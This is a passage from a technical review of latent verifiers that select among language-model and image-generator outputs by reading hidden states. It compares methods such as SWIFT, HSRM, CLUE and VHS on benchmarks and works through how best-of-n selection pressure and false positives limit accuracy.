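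Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT on six datasets with three generators. For each combination they trained it on 48,000 solutions, eight for each of 6,000 questions, and tested it on 500 other questions. They compared it with six text-based reward models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters. One of these was EurusRM-7B, and they also fine-tuned a copy of it on the same solutions that they used for SWIFT. These are the best-of-16 accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B on five of the datasets:

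| Dataset | One sample | Best of the six text models | Fine-tuned Eurus | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 59.4% |
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 89.4% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 47.6% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 61.2% | 73.6% | 79.4% | 82.4% |

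The third column favours the text models because it shows the best score among the six on each dataset. SWIFT still leads by 7 points on MATH and more than 12 on code. The GSM8K differences are within the noise of a 500-question test. Averaged over all three generators and over best-of-4, 16 and 64, SWIFT beat the fine-tuned Eurus by 0.6 points on GSM8K, 6.4 on MATH and 8.0 on code.

SWIFT doesn't seem to need all the generator's layers. A version that used only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32, with about an eighth of the parameters, averaged 74.5% on the three mathematical datasets, compared with 74.6% for the full version. Guo and colleagues also trained a version on only the logits, the raw scores that the generator converts into next-token probabilities, because some companies expose these but not the hidden states. On MATH, with best-of-16 and Llama-3.1-8B, this version reached 54.4%, achieving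 more than half of the full version's improvement over a single sample.

### TrajSelector: a small language model on reasoning steps

*TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a far larger scorer, the 0.6-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and applies it to a generator that reasons at length, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The method splits the generator's reasoning into steps at blank lines and keeps the last layer's hidden state at the end of each step. A linear layer converts these vectors to the scorer's width, and the scorer then processes them as if they were tokens.

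This is large for a latent verifier, but it still saves a lot of computation. If a deliberation has 10,000 tokens and 500 steps, the small model processes 500 vectors, whereas a text verifier with 7 billion parameters processes all 10,000 tokens and does roughly 200 times as much arithmetic.

For each step, the scorer outputs probabilities for "right", "wrong" and a neutral class that Yu and colleagues call a buffer. The three probabilities add up to 1. The step's score is the probability of "right", and the solution's score is the average of its steps' scores.

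The buffer is there because of how the steps get their labels. Nobody has judged them individually, so every step simply inherits the label of the final answer. A correct solution to the apple problem might begin by multiplying 35 by 10,000, notice the mistake and start again, and the mistaken step would still carry the label "right". To limit the damage from such labels, the loss for a solution with T steps is

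L = −(1/T) Σₜ [y log(pₜ^right + pₜ^buffer) + (1 − y) log(pₜ^wrong + pₜ^buffer)].

If the scorer gives the mistaken step probabilities of 0.1 for "right", 0.2 for "wrong" and 0.7 for the buffer, the step's loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. With only two classes and the same 0.1 for "right", the loss would be −log 0.1, or 2.30, and training would push the scorer strongly towards labelling the mistake "right". Yu and colleagues found that the three-class version selected better solutions than an ordinary two-class one.

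The loss as written doesn't rule out a scorer that puts all its probability on the buffer at every step. Such a scorer would have zero loss on correct and incorrect solutions alike, so its scores could not distinguish them. The trained scorer evidently doesn't do this, since it selects much better than chance, but the loss alone doesn't explain why.

Yu and colleagues trained the scorer on 133,700 solutions, half of them correct, to problems from two public mathematics collections. They tested it on six sets of competition problems, with 32 solutions per problem. The table shows how many problems each method got right. It includes EurusPRM, the best of the seven text-based reward models in their comparison. The averages in the last row weight each benchmark equally.

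| Benchmark (problems) | Random choice | Majority vote | EurusPRM | TrajSelector | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC-23 (40) | 34 | 36 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| AIME-24 (30) | 17 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| AIME-25 (30) | 12 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| BeyondAIME (100) | 17 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 46 |
| HMMT-25 (30) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| BRUMO-25 (30) | 16 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 23 |
| **Total (260)** | **104** | **124** | **127** | **137** | **168** |
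| **Average accuracy** | **46.44%** | **54.17%** | **54.67%** | **58.78%** | **70.17%** |

(The paper prints 71.83% for the oracle and 54.47% for EurusPRM, but its own counts give the figures above.)

A perfect selector would have solved 64 more problems than random choice. TrajSelector solved 33 more and majority voting 20 more. Voting is a meaningful baseline for a latent verifier because it needs no trained verifier and works well on problems with a single numerical answer. TrajSelector's lead over voting was only 13 problems out of 260, six of them from BeyondAIME.

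The lead was smaller with the other generators, at seven problems with Qwen3-4B and three with Qwen3-14B. The paper prints an average of 67.86% for TrajSelector with the 14B model, which would be a large improvement on the 60.25% for voting, but the average calculated from the counts is 62.3%. TrajSelector led with all three generators, but the evidence for a large advantage comes from only one.

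### HSRM: learning from pairs of solutions to the same problem

Li and Zhu also use the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, but their verifier, HSRM (Hidden-State Reward Model), is about 200 to 300 times smaller than TrajSelector's. It converts each hidden state to 256 numbers, passes the sequence through two Transformer layers, averages the results and computes a single score from the average. It doesn't score individual steps or use step labels.

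HSRM's loss differs more from the others' than its architecture does. LiLaVe and SWIFT learn to predict whether each solution is correct, taken on its own. That rewards them for recognising easy problems, which is useless in best-of-n selection. HSRM learns from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. If P is the set of correct solutions, N the set of incorrect ones and sᵢ the score of solution i, the loss for a problem is

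L = (1 / (|P| |N|)) Σ_{i∈P} Σ_{j∈N} log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The eight apple solutions form 15 such pairs, three correct times five incorrect. A pair in which the correct solution scores 1.0 and the incorrect one 0.2 adds log(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.37, to the sum. With the scores swapped, it would add 1.17. The loss depends only on score differences within pairs, so raising all eight scores equally because the problem looks easy leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't require any order among the three correct solutions. Problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect form no pairs, so they don't contribute to training.

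Li and Zhu tested this choice by training the same scorer with different losses on solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K, the pairwise loss gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.718 and a best-of-8 accuracy of 85.9%. Predicting each solution's correctness separately, as SWIFT does, gave 0.687 and 83.9%. On MATH-500, the pairwise loss raised the AUROC from 0.587 to 0.620 but barely changed accuracy. The pairwise loss therefore seems to help, but not enough to reliably separate right from wrong solutions on harder problems.

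The scorer's architecture matters less. A simpler scorer with a fifth of the parameters processes each step separately and averages the results. Its accuracy on GSM8K came within 0.3 points of HSRM's with all four Qwen3 generators. Like SWIFT's results, this suggests that the generator's hidden states already contain most of what a scorer could learn by relating the steps to each other.

Training on more problems improved the ranking. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, increasing the training set from 25 to 500 problems raised the within-problem AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716 and accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2%. Each problem had 64 solutions, so the larger set had 32,000.

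In the main experiments, Li and Zhu compared HSRM with EORM, a text verifier with about 55 million parameters, using four Qwen3 generators and four mathematical benchmarks. HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of the 16 combinations. It also beat EORM in all six comparisons with Llama generators, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.6 to 4.5 on MATH-500. Both verifiers were trained on the same solutions, so neither had the advantage of better training solutions.

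However, EORM is a weaker baseline than its size suggests. It has only two Transformer layers, which at its width account for about 14 million parameters, and most of the rest are probably in the token embedding table. Li and Zhu's description doesn't suggest that it was pretrained on large amounts of text, so it probably had to learn language from scratch, like their text-only version of HSRM.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with about 7 billion parameters, is a much stronger baseline. HSRM nearly matched it on GSM8K but scored lower on MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench, most clearly on AIME. HSRM was trained on only 20 AIME problems, which may explain part of that gap. Li and Zhu did not retrain the process reward model on their generators' solutions, which might have improved its results further.

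After training only on GSM8K's grade-school problems, HSRM was also tested on selecting solutions to much harder olympiad problems from OlympiadBench. It beat EORM with all four Qwen3 generators and stayed close to the process reward model. Training only on MATH-500 gave the same pattern. All the verifiers scored far below the oracle, so many of the olympiad problems had a correct candidate solution that none of them reliably picked.

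Some of what HSRM learns evidently isn't specific to one set of problems, but it may be little more than the generator's confidence. When Li and Zhu trained HSRM on OlympiadBench itself, it beat the best simple score based on token probabilities or length by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Their transfer test doesn't include those simple scores, which need no training. If these scores did as well as the GSM8K-trained HSRM, the transfer result would be weaker evidence that HSRM recognizes sound reasoning in general.

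### ReProbe: labels for individual steps

All four of these verifiers get their labels from final answers. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model that sees the reference answer to judge every step. The judge is either DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, or the generator itself. This allows training on tasks such as proofs and planning, where a final answer is little guide to whether the steps are correct, but the labels depend on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human labels on 95% of steps in one mathematical dataset and about 90% elsewhere. Labelling is also expensive, though the paper gives its cost as $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another.

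The probe is a small Transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters. One version takes the hidden states of all layers at every token, and another takes attention weights and logits. Ni and colleagues trained both on about 32,000 solutions to math problems, then tested them on math, planning and general-knowledge questions.

ReProbe detected incorrect steps well, especially outside mathematics, where it did better than all eight text-based process reward models tested. The benefit for best-of-n was much smaller. With Qwen3-8B and 10 solutions per problem (five for planning), average accuracy over eight datasets was 59.8% for a single sample and 61.5% when the best process reward models selected the solution. Selection with the hidden-state versions of ReProbe reached 61.9% and 62.3%, and the best version, which uses attention weights and logits, reached 62.8%.

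With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, ReProbe averaged 60.6% over five datasets. Choosing the solution to which the generator assigned the highest probability also averaged 60.6%, so in this setting a probe trained on step labels had no overall advantage over a score that needs no training. The best process reward model averaged 63.0%.

Good transfer does not seem to be guaranteed either. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) later trained new versions of ReProbe with about 20 million parameters and used them to guide the generator step by step as it wrote solutions (*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*). They report that this guidance helped less on commonsense questions than on mathematics and logic.

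### What the designs assume, and which comparisons are fair

| Verifier | Hidden states | Scorer | Labels | Training solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | Last 16 tokens, five layers | Decision trees | Final answer | About 5,000 per benchmark |
| SWIFT | Every token, all layers | Two weighted sums, about 0.27 million parameters | Final answer | 48,000 per dataset |
| TrajSelector | End of each thinking step, last layer | Language model, 0.6 billion parameters | Final answer, copied to every step | 133,700 |
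| HSRM | End of each step, last layer | Small Transformer, 2 to 3.5 million parameters | Final answer, compared within each problem | 32,000 for GSM8K |
| ReProbe (hidden-state version) | Every token, all layers | Small Transformer, under 10 million parameters | A language model's verdict on each step | About 32,000 |

LiLaVe can detect an early mistake only if it leaves some trace in the last 16 tokens of the solution. SWIFT can use evidence from anywhere in the solution, but only if a weighted sum can extract it from a single token. HSRM and TrajSelector rely on line breaks and punctuation to mark where steps end, and on the hidden state at that point to summarise the step. TrajSelector also uses the average quality of the steps as a guide to the answer, so a solution with 40 sound steps and one fatal error could still score well.

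The verifiers also differ in how closely their training problems match the problems they are tested on. LiLaVe, SWIFT and HSRM were mostly trained on the same kind of problems as the test problems. This suits a company that gets a steady stream of similar questions and has correct answers for some of them. TrajSelector and ReProbe were trained once on general mathematical collections and then tested on new benchmarks, which is closer to how people use a general-purpose assistant.

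This difference affects the comparisons with text verifiers. Most of the text verifiers in these papers were off-the-shelf models trained on other generators' solutions, while the latent verifiers were trained on solutions from the same generator they were judging. The mismatch may be especially large for TrajSelector, because many of the off-the-shelf models it was compared with were built for ordinary worked solutions rather than long reasoning traces with many false starts. These comparisons can help a user decide whether to download a text verifier or train a latent one, but they can't show whether hidden states are more informative than text.

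The comparison between SWIFT and the fine-tuned Eurus is the most informative for that question, because both learned from the same 48,000 solutions and scored the same candidates, and Eurus began as a capable language model with reward training. SWIFT did better on average on each of the five datasets in the table above, although its lead on GSM8K was negligible. The main reservation is that Guo and colleagues could only use a light form of fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap.

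Majority voting is a more serious omission. Guo and colleagues leave it out of their main comparison, although every task in it has answers that a program can match, and Li and Zhu don't report it either. Some of the gains over a single sample in both papers may therefore have been possible without a verifier. Results were mixed in the papers that did report voting. TrajSelector did better than voting, while LiLaVe's best-of-n did worse at larger n. With Qwen3-8B, the hidden-state versions of ReProbe scored lower than voting on GSM8K (96.1% against 97.6%) but higher on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

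None of these papers compares its verifier with another of the five on the same candidates, and their published accuracies aren't directly comparable. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, SWIFT reached 59.4% on MATH and HSRM reached 56.8% on MATH-500. But SWIFT chose among 16 solutions and HSRM among eight, the test problems and sampling temperatures were different, and SWIFT was trained on 6,000 problems while HSRM was trained on 150 for that benchmark. Results also vary within a single paper. With thinking mode off, Li and Zhu's best-of-8 accuracies for HSRM with Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 range from about 67% to 78% between experiments. Ranking the designs would require training them all on one set of solutions and testing them on the same candidates.

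## Latent verifiers without a trained scorer, and for images and latent reasoning

LiLaVe, SWIFT, TrajSelector, HSRM and ReProbe all fit a scorer to the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning. Four other methods each change part of this design. CLUE replaces the trained scorer with two averages, and Latent Velocity Entropy uses no labels at all. VHS scores images before the generator has finished them, and Latent Thinking Optimization scores the reasoning of a language model that doesn't write it out.

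### CLUE: distance from an average

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, work with reasoning models, which mark the start and end of their deliberation with special tokens. CLUE takes the hidden states of every layer at just these two positions and subtracts the first set from the second:

Δh = h_end − h_start

The result is the activation delta, a table with one row per layer. All candidates for a problem have the same h_start because the text up to that point is identical, so subtracting it doesn't change how they differ from one another. The subtraction is meant to make solutions to different problems comparable.

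CLUE then needs past solutions with known labels. The success centroid V_succ is the average activation delta of the correct ones, and the failure centroid V_fail is the average for the incorrect ones. The distance from a new solution to a centroid is the straight-line distance in each layer, averaged over the L layers:

d(Δh, V) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖Δhₗ − Vₗ‖

CLUE classifies a solution as correct if it is closer to the success centroid than to the failure centroid. But it ranks candidates only by their distance to the success centroid, with the closest ranked first.

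Suppose the generator has one layer and two numbers in each hidden state. Three correct past solutions have deltas of (3, 1), (5, 0) and (4, 2), and three incorrect ones have (1, 4), (0, 2) and (2, 3). The success centroid is (4, 1) and the failure centroid is (1, 3).

| Candidate | Activation delta | Distance to success | Distance to failure | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2) | 1.41 | 2.24 | correct |
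| B | (2, 3) | 2.83 | 1.00 | incorrect |
| C | (6, 0) | 2.24 | 5.83 | correct |

CLUE favours solutions that resemble a typical success, so it returns A rather than C, even though C is much further from the past failures. A linear probe favours extreme solutions because it scores them with a weighted sum along the line between the centroids. For example, three times the first number minus twice the second would score A at 5 and C at 18, so the probe would return C.

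Liang and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient descent, but it still learns from 20,000 labelled solutions, half of them correct, to problems from MATH and from past years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. That is four times as many as a typical LiLaVe needed. For a generator the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the two centroids would contain about 262,000 numbers, nearly as many as SWIFT's 270,000 parameters. The version published at the ACL conference, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2026), restricts the method to tasks with a reliable way of telling success from failure.

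The table shows accuracy with 64 candidates per problem. CLUE used the same centroids from mathematics for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Generator | Benchmark | One sample | Vote of all 64 | CLUE's first choice | Vote of CLUE's top 16 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 24 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| | AIME 25 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
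| | GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 83.8% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 24 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| | AIME 25 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| | GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 24 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| | AIME 25 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| | GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% | 94.9% |

The largest gain is in the first row, from 56.7% to 70.0%. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so this is a rise from 17 correct answers to 21. None of the other five AIME rows has a gain of more than two problems. Across all six rows, the ordinary vote was correct on 128 of 180 problems, CLUE's first choice on 132, and the vote among its top 16 on 137.

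CLUE works best when it discards three quarters of the candidates and majority voting picks the answer from the rest. Using only its top-ranked candidate is less reliable. On GPQA, this did worse than ordinary majority voting with two of the three generators, and with Polaris-4B it did worse than a random sample.

Liang and colleagues also had CLUE classify individual solutions. It correctly classified 80.9% of Nemotron's AIME 24 solutions, while GPT-4o, judging only the part after the deliberation, correctly classified 58.6%. On a broader set of questions from physics, law, finance and the humanities, CLUE correctly classified only 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions. Of those 4,000 solutions, 2,737 had the same label, so giving them all that label would have been correct for 68% of them.

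CLUE seemed to work better with generators trained by reinforcement learning than with two trained mainly to imitate worked solutions. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation exposes a model to little wrong reasoning. When a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, read solutions from the imitation-trained generators and supplied the hidden states, accuracy on AIME 24 rose from 76.7% to 80.0% in one case and from 80.0% to 83.3% in another. Each gain is a single problem, so the explanation remains tentative.

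### Latent Velocity Entropy: no labels

As a model writes, its hidden state changes from one token to the next. *Beyond Logits* (ICML 2026) reports that these changes are often more concentrated in successful than in unsuccessful reasoning. Its method, Latent Velocity Entropy, uses this difference to choose among candidates without any training.

A simple calculation, which may differ in detail from the method's own, shows how concentration can become a score. Let vₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ be the size of the change at step t, and let pₜ = vₜ / Σvₜ be its share of the total. The entropy of these shares is

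H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

If one solution makes four changes of size 1, each share is 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits. If another makes changes of size 7, 1, 1 and 1, its entropy is 1.36 bits, so a selector that prefers concentrated changes returns the second solution. The largest possible entropy is the logarithm of the number of changes, so longer solutions tend to have higher entropy just because they contain more changes. Dividing by that maximum removes this effect.

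*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses a different measure of concentration and applies it to the model's probabilities for possible answers instead of its hidden states. For K steps with a shift of size Jₖ at step k, the measure is (ΣJₖ)² / (K ΣJₖ²). It equals 1 for the four even changes and 0.48 for the uneven ones.

A possible reason why concentration might predict success comes from *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a theoretical paper that models reasoning as many easy steps within clusters and rare, hard jumps between them. For example, rearranging an equation is an easy step, while seeing which theorem to apply is a jump. If a jump causes a large change in the hidden state, a solution that finds the key idea will have more concentrated changes than one that keeps rearranging equations. But a model can also jump to a wrong idea, and the size of the change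 wouldn't show whether the idea was right.

According to *Beyond Logits*, the method remained useful across four reasoning benchmarks even where confidence-based scores failed, and it worked especially well on mathematics. On MATH-500, a normalised version nearly matched majority voting with far fewer samples. Most latent verifiers reduce only the compute needed to judge candidates, but this method also reduces the number of candidates to generate. It could also help with essays and other tasks where voting is impossible, though the mathematics results are only indirect evidence for that.

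Several related methods also work without labels. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) measures how far the hidden states move from start to end, how much they change along the way, and how directly they approach their final position. It reports that selecting answers with these signals used up to 70% fewer tokens than majority voting, with average accuracy at least as high. *The Tell-Tale Norm* selects responses by the length of the hidden-state vectors, which tends to be greater at critical reasoning steps.

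All these methods must assume in advance which pattern is a good sign. A pattern that tracks correctness on one task may not do so on another, as with the early answers in Kirin's logic questions. If concentrated changes were a bad sign on some new task, a method that prefers them would systematically pick worse candidates. A small labelled sample would be enough to check this.

### VHS: judging images before they exist

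Many image generators work on a compressed grid of numbers instead of pixels. A Transformer turns random noise into a compressed image, and a separate decoder expands it into pixels. The usual verifier is a language model that also accepts images. It needs the finished picture, which an image encoder such as CLIP converts back into vectors.

Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, remove most of this work. Their Verifier on Hidden States, or VHS, reads an intermediate layer of SANA-Sprint, a generator that produces an image in a single pass through 20 layers. For each candidate:

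1. The generator runs from new random noise up to layer 7 and stops.
2. A small network converts the hidden states, one for each of 1,024 positions in the image, into the input format of a language model with half a billion parameters.
3. The language model receives the user's prompt as well and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the image matches it. The score is the probability of the answer, with a minus sign if the answer is "no".

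Only the highest-scoring candidate goes through the remaining layers and is decoded into an image. These steps involve no random choices, so the layer-7 states already determine the finished image, but the verifier has to predict how it will turn out.

Generating and scoring one candidate takes 102 milliseconds with VHS and 277 with the CLIP-based verifier. The published timings for n candidates fit a total of about 102n + 160 milliseconds with VHS, where the 160 is the time taken to finish the winning candidate, and 277n with the CLIP-based verifier. VHS therefore takes about 49% less time for four candidates, and the reduction approaches 63% as n grows.

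Both verifiers get the same amount of time on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. A single image from SANA-Sprint scores 71.6%.

| Time budget | CLIP-based verifier | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ms | 75.4% (best of 2) | 78.1% (best of 4) |
| 1,100 ms | 78.8% (best of 4) | 80.5% (best of 9) |
| 1,650 ms | 80.4% (best of 6) | 80.9% (best of 15) |

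With four candidates each, the CLIP-based verifier scores 78.8% and VHS scores 78.1%. VHS's advantage therefore comes from scoring more candidates in the same time, not from selecting better among a given set. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because going from nine candidates to fifteen adds only 0.4 points.

GenEval's automatic evaluator labelled the about 118,000 images used to train VHS. The results therefore show how well VHS predicts that evaluator's judgements, which might differ from people's for some images. The gains were much smaller with a second generator, PixArt-α-DMD, where VHS scored between 0.7 points below and 0.5 points above the CLIP-based verifier at equal time.

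Updates to a generator might break a verifier that reads its hidden states. Bucciarelli and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning SANA-Sprint on attractive images without retraining VHS. Scores fell with both verifiers, but VHS's lead over the other grew from 1.4 to 2.4 points.

*Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) applies the same idea to generators that edit images over many steps. Its verifier scores each starting noise using an early map of where the edit is taking effect, and discards weak candidates without decoding them. Stopping early should save more computation here, because each rejected candidate would otherwise go through all the remaining steps.

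### Latent Thinking Optimization: no written reasoning

Huginn-3.5B is an experimental language model that does its reasoning in hidden states. It starts from random noise and applies the same block of layers 32 times by default. Each pass produces a new set of hidden states, called a latent thought, and a small decoder turns the last one into a written answer. Different starting noise can lead to different answers, so best-of-n selection is possible, but there are no written steps between the question and the answer.

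A text verifier can judge Huginn's final answer but not the 31 latent thoughts before the last, because they aren't text. Translating these thoughts into words partly solves this. *Lapras* (2026), which describes a time-series model that also reasons in hidden states, passes each latent thought through the model's output layer to see which words it makes likely. One latent thought can make several words likely at once, so no single sentence captures it fully. The translation also starts from the hidden states, so any method that judges these intermediate steps must read them, whether it scores them directly or turns them into text.

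Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, score sequences of latent thoughts directly. They sampled five sequences for each training problem and trained a classifier, the latent reward model, to predict from a sequence whether the final answer was correct. The classifier does not learn whether any individual thought is sound, but it can make its prediction from the first few thoughts, and its accuracy improves for a while as it receives more.

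Their selection rule is softer than best-of-n. It draws one of the n candidates at random and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β),

where r is the candidate's score, r_max is the highest score among the n, and β controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. With β = 0.1 and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.37 and 0.002, so the rule returns the first candidate 73% of the time and the second 27%. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. Du and colleagues prefer the softer rule because their reward model makes mistakes, and always taking the top score would exploit them.

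The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems, a set of commonsense questions and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP). Chain-of-Embedding, from *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, is another score that needs neither labels nor training. It has two versions, and the table shows the better one for each benchmark.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
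|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 32.6 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 26.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | 33.0 | 25.9 | 51.6 | 50.7 | 28.0 |
| Vote weighted by the latent reward model | 37.5 | 30.1 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| Latent Thinking Optimization | 38.5 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 29.9 |

The gains are modest. They are surprisingly small on SVAMP, where selection added only 2.1 points even though the reward model's AUROC was close to 1. This is probably because Huginn usually gets all its attempts at a SVAMP problem right or all of them wrong, so the high AUROC mostly reflects which problems Huginn can solve. Majority voting doesn't help on SVAMP either, which is consistent with this explanation.

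Du and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary language models by treating successive layers as successive thoughts. With Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 22.3% for one sample, 27.5% with majority voting and 38.9% with their method. These models write out their reasoning, so a text verifier could be used instead of a latent one.

### Hidden states, scorers and labels

In these four methods, which hidden states the scorer reads seems to matter more than how complex the scorer is. When Bucciarelli and colleagues moved VHS from layer 7 to layer 1, its GenEval score at 1,100 milliseconds fell from 80.5% to 71.3%, no better than a single image. Layer 19 gave 76.5%. They suggest that the first layers are too close to noise, while the last ones mostly represent fine visual detail rather than which objects are where. Replacing the language model with one three times as large lowered the score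 to 78.4%, partly because the larger verifier is slower and can score fewer candidates in that time.

The selection rule made little difference for Huginn. A vote weighted by the latent reward model came within about one percentage point of Latent Thinking Optimization on every benchmark. Du and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include ordinary best-of-n, so it can't show how much the softer rule helped.

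Labels made a larger difference. Chain-of-Embedding and the latent reward model both started from Huginn's latent thoughts, but only the reward model had learned from correct and incorrect answers, and only it clearly improved results on the mathematics benchmarks. Labels may not be the only reason, because Chain-of-Embedding reduces the sequence to a single fixed measure of how the hidden states change, while the reward model could use all of their contents. But using those contents also depends on labels. The size of a change can be measured without them, but its direction in a space of thousands of dimensions means little until labelled examples show which directions go with correct answers. CLUE's averages are about the simplest way to learn those directions. The results for Latent Velocity Entropy suggest that the size of the changes alone is sometimes informative, at least in mathematics.

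## Selection pressure and why a good scorer can fail at large n

The verifiers described so far mostly chose among 64 or fewer candidates. Accuracy at larger n depends partly on arithmetic that is the same for every verifier, whatever its input.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

Selection pressure is how far a selection rule shifts the outputs away from what the generator would normally produce. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let P(y) be the probability that the generator writes solution y to a given problem, and Qₙ(y) the probability that best-of-n returns it. Then

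KL(Qₙ ‖ P) = Σ_y Qₙ(y) log(Qₙ(y) / P(y)).

The ratio in the logarithm is how many times more likely selection makes that solution, and the sum averages the logarithm over the solutions that best-of-n returns. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. For n = 1 the divergence is zero, because best-of-1 returns whatever the generator writes.

To calculate it for larger n, describe each candidate by its rank u, the share of the generator's solutions that score lower. The winner's rank is below u only if all n candidates rank below u, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore makes a solution at rank u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winners gives

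log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers used it as the exact value. The bound is nearly exact when the generator almost never writes the same output twice, which is typical of long worked solutions, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. For example, if the generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier prefers 1, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

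| n | KL at most (nats) | Top 1/n of scores | Chance that the winner is in the top 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 25% | 68% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3% | 64% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.1% | 63% |

The last column shows why people say that the winner comes from roughly the top 1/n of scores. On average, one of n random candidates falls in that range, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 63% for large n. The winner is in the top 3/n at least 95% of the time. At n = 1,024, the result therefore depends almost entirely on how reliable the verifier is among the 0.3% of the generator's solutions that it scores highest.

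The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never larger than n, so best-of-n can't make any solution more than n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If the generator writes a certain misleading solution once in a million attempts, best-of-1,024 returns it at most about 0.1% of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that best-of-n only returns outputs the generator could already produce, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on n and on how rare the exploit is. He also warns against treating the divergence as a measure of danger. A large shift does no harm if the verifier is accurate on the selected outputs, and even a small shift can favour a mistake that was already fairly common.

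### One false positive in a hundred

Suppose that for some problem 30% of the generator's solutions are correct, 69% are plainly wrong, and 1% are false positives. The verifier scores every correct solution above every plainly wrong one, but scores the false positives above everything else. Best-of-n then returns a correct solution when the n candidates include at least one correct solution and no false positive. The chance of no false positive is 0.99ⁿ. From this we subtract the chance that all the candidates are plainly wrong, 0.69ⁿ:

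accuracy = 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

| n | At least one false positive | All plainly wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 23% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% | 88% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.3% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 0% | 8% |

Accuracy rises quickly at first because a few extra candidates make it very likely that at least one is correct. After n = 10, adding candidates barely increases that likelihood, but each one still has a 1% chance of being a false positive. From n = 120 onward, best-of-n does worse than a single random solution, even though about 36 of the 120 candidates are correct.

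The AUROC for this problem is 69/70, or 98.6%, at every n, because only one wrong solution in 70 is a false positive. The verifier is therefore excellent at ranking ordinary pairs but almost useless for choosing among 256 candidates. As in the earlier example with 100 solutions, average ranking quality is a poor guide to the reliability of the highest scores.

Making false positives rarer changes the best n only a little, but it greatly reduces the accuracy lost by choosing an n that is too large. If false positives make up 0.1% of solutions instead of 1%, with plainly wrong solutions at 69.9%, the peak moves only from n = 10 to about n = 16, where accuracy reaches 98%. Accuracy then declines about ten times more slowly, to 94% at n = 64 and 36% at n = 1,024.

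### Plateau, return or collapse

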